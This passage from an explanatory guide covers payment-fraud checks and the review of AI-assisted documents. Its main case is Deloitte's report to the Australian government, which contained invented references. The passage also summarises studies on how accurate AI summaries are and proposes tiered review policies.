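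A name match is weaker evidence than a mismatch because the check confirms who holds the account, not that the company owes them money. Finance therefore still has to call to confirm the payment when the name matches. A criminal may have opened an account in a name very like the supplier's. In a fraud like the one against Arup, the fake executive can name the real holder of each account as the payee, so every name will match.

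Small differences, such as a trading name in place of a registered one, can also cause false alarms. Staff who see these every day may start to ignore them, so when the company confirms a name, it should correct its records.

### After a mistaken payment

An employee who realises that a payment was fraudulent should immediately call the bank and ask it to recall the money. In the United States the company should also report the payment to IC3, whatever the amount. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion in stolen money from 3,900 incidents of several kinds, including BEC, and succeeded in freezing $679 million, or 58 per cent.

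These were cases in which the FBI could act, so the figure doesn't measure a typical victim's chances. In AFP's survey, 30 per cent of organisations that experienced payments fraud recovered more than three-quarters of the lost money, and 20 per cent recovered none.

One of the FBI's successes depended on checking a payment after it was sent. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account, which the FBI had already had frozen after a complaint about another fraud in March. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions were valid, and the sending bank was able to recall the money.

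## Reviewing AI-assisted documents before use: Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A confirmation call can protect a payment, but someone has to compare a summary, briefing or report with its sources to establish whether it is correct. A review policy is an organisation's rule on who checks a document, and against which sources, before anyone uses it. Deloitte Australia had such a policy in 2025 and still gave the Australian government a report with invented references and an invented quotation from a judge.

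### What Deloitte delivered

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system the government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000), and Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

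Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors and alerted the media. On 22 August, an Australian Financial Review journalist asked about four works in the footnotes. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either, and an article by Terry Carney had the wrong title.

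Deloitte replied to the department that evening that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist showed that this was wrong, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released. The report's main text quoted two sentences by a Federal Court judge on who has to prove a welfare debt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order. The order contains neither the sentences nor any paragraphs with those numbers. The report also misspelled the judge's name and in three places gave the case the number of an unrelated migration case.

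In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had finished the review and were preparing the report for delivery when they used AI tools. They used the tools to shorten an existing summary of the court case, complete the citations and put them into a standard style. Staff then checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

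These tasks sound clerical, which may be why nobody treated the results as new text. But a language model asked to complete a citation can make up a plausible title or page number.

### Disclosure and refund

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to one use of AI, the analysis of computer code. In a letter of 8 September, the department objected that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. According to the letter, Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

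The revised report mentions AI in an appendix, quoted by Malay Mail (2025), that names a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o under the department's own licence. According to Deloitte's covering letter, this addition records the agreed use in the technical part of the review. The letter does not mention any disclosure of the two later uses, the ones that went wrong. A more useful disclosure would state which task the AI did and who checked the result.

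Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter to the head of the department on 14 October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm repaid the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the contract. The Department of Finance told senators it had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers.

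Deloitte says the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since most of the work concerned computer code and official records. But invented evidence gives readers less reason to trust the rest of a report, as the department also pointed out in its letter.

### Which check would have caught each error

| Error | Check that would have found it |
|---|---|
| A non-existent book, cited six times | Searching for the title in the publisher's catalogue |
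| A real article under the wrong title | Opening the article |
| An invented quotation from a judge | Searching the court's order for the quoted words |
| Another quotation from the order, cited to paragraph 30 instead of 9 | The same search |
| The case number of a migration case | Looking up the number in a database of judgments |

None of these checks requires legal training, and most take a minute or two. The references could have been checked even faster. Deloitte had given the AI tool its complete source list along with the draft citations. If that list was correct, comparing the references before and after formatting in an ordinary word processor would have highlighted every title the tool had changed or added.

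The department also checked the footnotes before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults, nine in links and three in page numbers. The invented works that the journalist later asked about had no links, so the official's check could not expose them.

Late changes are especially risky. Deloitte used AI after the substantive work had ended, and the timetable left one day for the department's comments and one for formatting. A review policy should therefore require anyone who uses AI on an approved document to send the changed parts back for review, even if the change was meant to affect only the layout.

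### The replacement references

Deloitte's first corrections show why a reviewer needs to check more than whether a source exists. The report had cited one of the invented Crawford books six times, for different pages. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. It replaced the invented article on social security with a real one on the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office.

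Deloitte kept the report's statements and looked for new sources to support them, whereas a writer normally finds a source first and then writes what it supports. Karp, a reporter at the Australian Financial Review, wrote that the revised report contained new citation errors and that two academics questioned whether their work was relevant to it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

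To catch an irrelevant source, a reviewer has to read the cited pages and check whether they support the sentence. This takes longer than looking up a title and often requires knowledge of the subject.

Numbers need checking as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, describes a second Deloitte report, on a merger of three universities, for which Western Australia paid A$166,000. Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. This report also had invented references, and an appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they added up to A$659 million. Nobody has established whether AI caused the wrong total, but a reviewer who added the two costs would have found the error. *Revise and resubmit* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that outsiders discovered the false references in this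 case too.

### How accurate are AI summaries?

Invented sources are easy to spot once somebody looks for them. A summary can also go wrong by making a cautious statement sound more general than it was. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from scientific and medical journals.

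The researchers checked whether summaries turned a result about some patients into a statement about patients in general, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the abstracts, 65 of the summaries contained one.

Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries worse, raising the number with a broad conclusion from 65 to 80. An employee who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore trust the answer more without getting a better one.

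DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the summaries experts had written of the full articles for a medical journal.

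These figures overstate the harm, because a change of tense is often harmless and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether each broad conclusion was justified. Small changes like these can still matter in an office. Suppose a supplier writes that "the two batches we tested in March met the standard", and the summary reads "the brackets meet the standard". The purchasing employee now appears to have the supplier's assurance about every bracket, when the supplier reported on only two batches.

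The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested a different task, answering questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, as EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) explains. The EBU (2025) gives these results:

| Finding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
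| Serious problem with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Major inaccuracy, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |
| Significant problem, Gemini only | 76% |

In the broadcasters' test, the assistants had to find suitable sources as well as report them correctly. Summarizing one email is easier, so the error rate should be lower. A question that requires Copilot to search the whole mailbox is closer to the test.

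### Do newer models do better?

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more. The odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.6 times as high in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries as in the original abstracts, and about nine times as high in ChatGPT-4o's. The broadcasters' results, by contrast, improved. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers, and the figure was 37 per cent in the BBC's share of the later study, according to ASIS International.

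Models can become better at finding facts and still leave out the qualifications attached to them. Suppliers have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither study gives an error rate for the assistants that offices use at the end of 2026. Neither study tested business email.

A company can measure the error rate of its AI assistant's summaries by having someone compare 50 recent summaries of real emails with the originals. If five contain a wrong or missing detail that could have affected a decision, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 22 per cent. At ten minutes per summary, the check takes a little over eight hours. The company should repeat it when the supplier changes the model.

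### Why reviewers miss errors

Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but AI writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. The invented references in the Deloitte report also looked genuine. Crawford is a real scholar who had written a book on the rule of law, and the false titles were listed with a real publisher, a year and page numbers.

Reviewers also tend to check what is in front of them, so if the source isn't open beside the document, they can judge only whether a statement sounds right. They will also find it hard to notice a line that an outsider planted, such as the false security alerts in the Copilot and Gemini summaries.

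Even people who are looking for errors can miss them. After the journalist's questions, officials checked the report's footnotes one by one. They flagged about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the final report, for reasons ranging from an outdated edition to a work that did not exist. The report cited an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman five times as "Report No 3 of 2017", when the correct number was 2. The officials marked the citation as wrong three times and as accurate twice. Long runs of correct entries may dull attention, much as approval fatigue does, although nothing in the documents explains this lapse.

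Checking each statement in a summary against its source does not reveal omissions. Suppose a supplier offers a price until 30 June for orders of at least 500 brackets, and the summary gives the price and the date but leaves out the minimum. Every statement in the summary is correct. To find the gap, a reviewer has to start from the supplier's email and check that each condition appears in the summary. A proper review therefore includes both checks.

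### What a spot check can find

Reviewers with little time often check a few statements at random. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements, two of which are wrong, and the reviewer checks five. The chance that all five are correct is

(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 0.553

so the reviewer finds at least one error about 45 per cent of the time. The chance of finding both is only about 5 per cent.

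| Statements checked out of 20 | Chance of finding at least one of two errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 14 | 92% |
| 19 | 100% |

These figures assume the reviewer recognises every error they see. If the document contains one wrong statement, checking five statements finds it only 25 per cent of the time. A spot check is therefore a poor way to clear a short document for use, because the reviewer has to check most of the text before the result is reliable.

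Checking a random sample of references works much better on a long document with many errors. Officials could not find the cited work for about 20 of the 140 references in the Deloitte report. Someone who looked up ten at random would have had about an 80 per cent chance of picking at least one of these. The check would have taken perhaps half an hour. Any error should lead to a full check, because it suggests that there are more.

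For most office documents, checking every name, amount, date and obligation is a better use of time than checking statements at random. People act on these details, and they are quick to compare with a source. If eight of the 20 statements contain such a detail, checking them at 45 seconds each takes six minutes. This will find both errors if they are among those eight and the reviewer compares carefully. It won't find an error in the other 12 statements, such as a wrong account of why a delivery was late, so the reviewer should also read the whole text once for sense.

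### Three levels of review

Few companies could afford to check every AI summary as thoroughly as a court document. The review should depend on what happens if the document is wrong:

| Use of the document | Who reviews it | Against what | What they record | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own use**, such as catching up on a long email thread | The employee | The original email, before acting on a request or saving new details | Nothing | The employee |
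| **Internal decision**, such as a comparison of suppliers for a manager | The author, then a colleague who knows the subject | The author checks every name, amount, date and obligation; the colleague goes through the sources for omissions | The sources, what the AI did and the colleague's name | The author |
| **Sent outside or relied on in law**, such as a client report, tender or contract | Somebody who did not write it, with an expert where necessary | Every reference, quotation, figure and obligation in the original source, with all sums recalculated | A completed checklist, what the AI did and the exact version approved | The senior person who signs it |

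The purchasing employee's summary of a week's emails starts at the first level. If the employee pastes it into a paper recommending one supplier over another, it moves to the second level, and somebody has to check it again. Many errors probably spread when summaries are reused like this, because the manager who receives the paper assumes the employee has read the emails.

The third level should cover documents that commit the company to something or that an outsider will rely on. A routine reply to a supplier, such as one confirming a meeting time, also goes outside the company, but it doesn't need a second reviewer because the employee can check it when approving it.

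One named person must be answerable for each document, and must explain and correct any error in it. Neither the AI tool nor the team as a whole can fill this role. If three people look over a document, each may assume that another opened the sources.

The record for the third level should list each reference with the address or file where the reviewer found it. "References checked" is a weak entry because a reviewer can write it after looking only at the formatting. A reviewer who has to record where they found each reference will discover when a cited book does not exist.

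Another AI tool can help find items to check, such as every date in a contract or references that don't appear in a library catalogue. The reviewer still has to open the source, since the second tool may accept the same plausible but made-up title.

### What existing rules require

Deloitte's rules were close to the third level on paper. Its letter to the Department of Finance describes training everyone on the team in the limits of AI and the importance of reviewing all output against source materials. The letter does not mention a named checker or a record for each reference, and without these a manager had no easy way to see that the review was incomplete.

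Government rules for staff tend to be clearer about who is responsible than about how to review AI-assisted work. Australian guidance on public AI tools says officials should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions. The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, asks for meaningful human control at the right stages. Both fit the last column of the table, because a person remains answerable however much the AI wrote. But an official reviewing a long briefing to a deadline also needs to know which details to check and what to record, and each department has to add those instructions itself.

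Canada's federal procurement department now requires suppliers to declare any use of AI in advance, paNOW reports, after it learned of false citations in some of Deloitte's earlier reports. A declaration lets the client decide which parts of a document to check more closely. Such a declaration would have helped the Australian department only if it had covered formatting and summarising as well as the analysis of code. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to declare AI use in every task, including those done just before delivery.

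Clients can also ask for the completed list of references, with the location of each source, and open ten of them themselves. This takes about half an hour, and a supplier who expects it has a good reason to do the work properly.

### Does review use up the time saved?

Government trials of Copilot give some idea of how much of the time saved could be lost again. In late 2024, 20,000 UK civil servants used it for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, the Government Digital Service reported in June 2025. That is about 130 minutes over a five-day week.

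Suppose one of them writes three documents a week for internal decisions. Each takes six minutes to check for names, amounts, dates and obligations, and a colleague spends another ten minutes looking for omissions. The reviews take 48 minutes, which leaves 82 of the 130 minutes. Documents for the employee's own use add little review time, because the employee opens the original only before acting on it.

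The true saving may be less than 26 minutes, because that figure comes from users' own estimates and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In a 2024 Australian government trial, staff reported saving up to an hour on tasks such as summarising and writing first drafts, but the evaluation found that checking and editing cancelled some of the gain. A company that wants to measure its own net time saving should count the reviewer's time as well as the author's.

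Review can cost more than the AI saves on a particular task. At five minutes each, checking all 140 references in the Deloitte report would have taken nearly 12 hours, or about A$2,300 at an assumed A$200 an hour. That is a small fraction of the A$97,587 that Deloitte repaid, but quite possibly more than the AI saved on formatting. Reference-management software would have been a better tool for formatting the references, because it copies the author, title and year from a stored record instead of generating them.

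Someone needs to check the references in a report with 140 of them whether or not AI was involved, since people also misquote judges and copy down the wrong page number. Much of the 12 hours is therefore time that any reliable report of this kind would take, and a firm that counts it as extra time for AI review was probably not doing the checks before.
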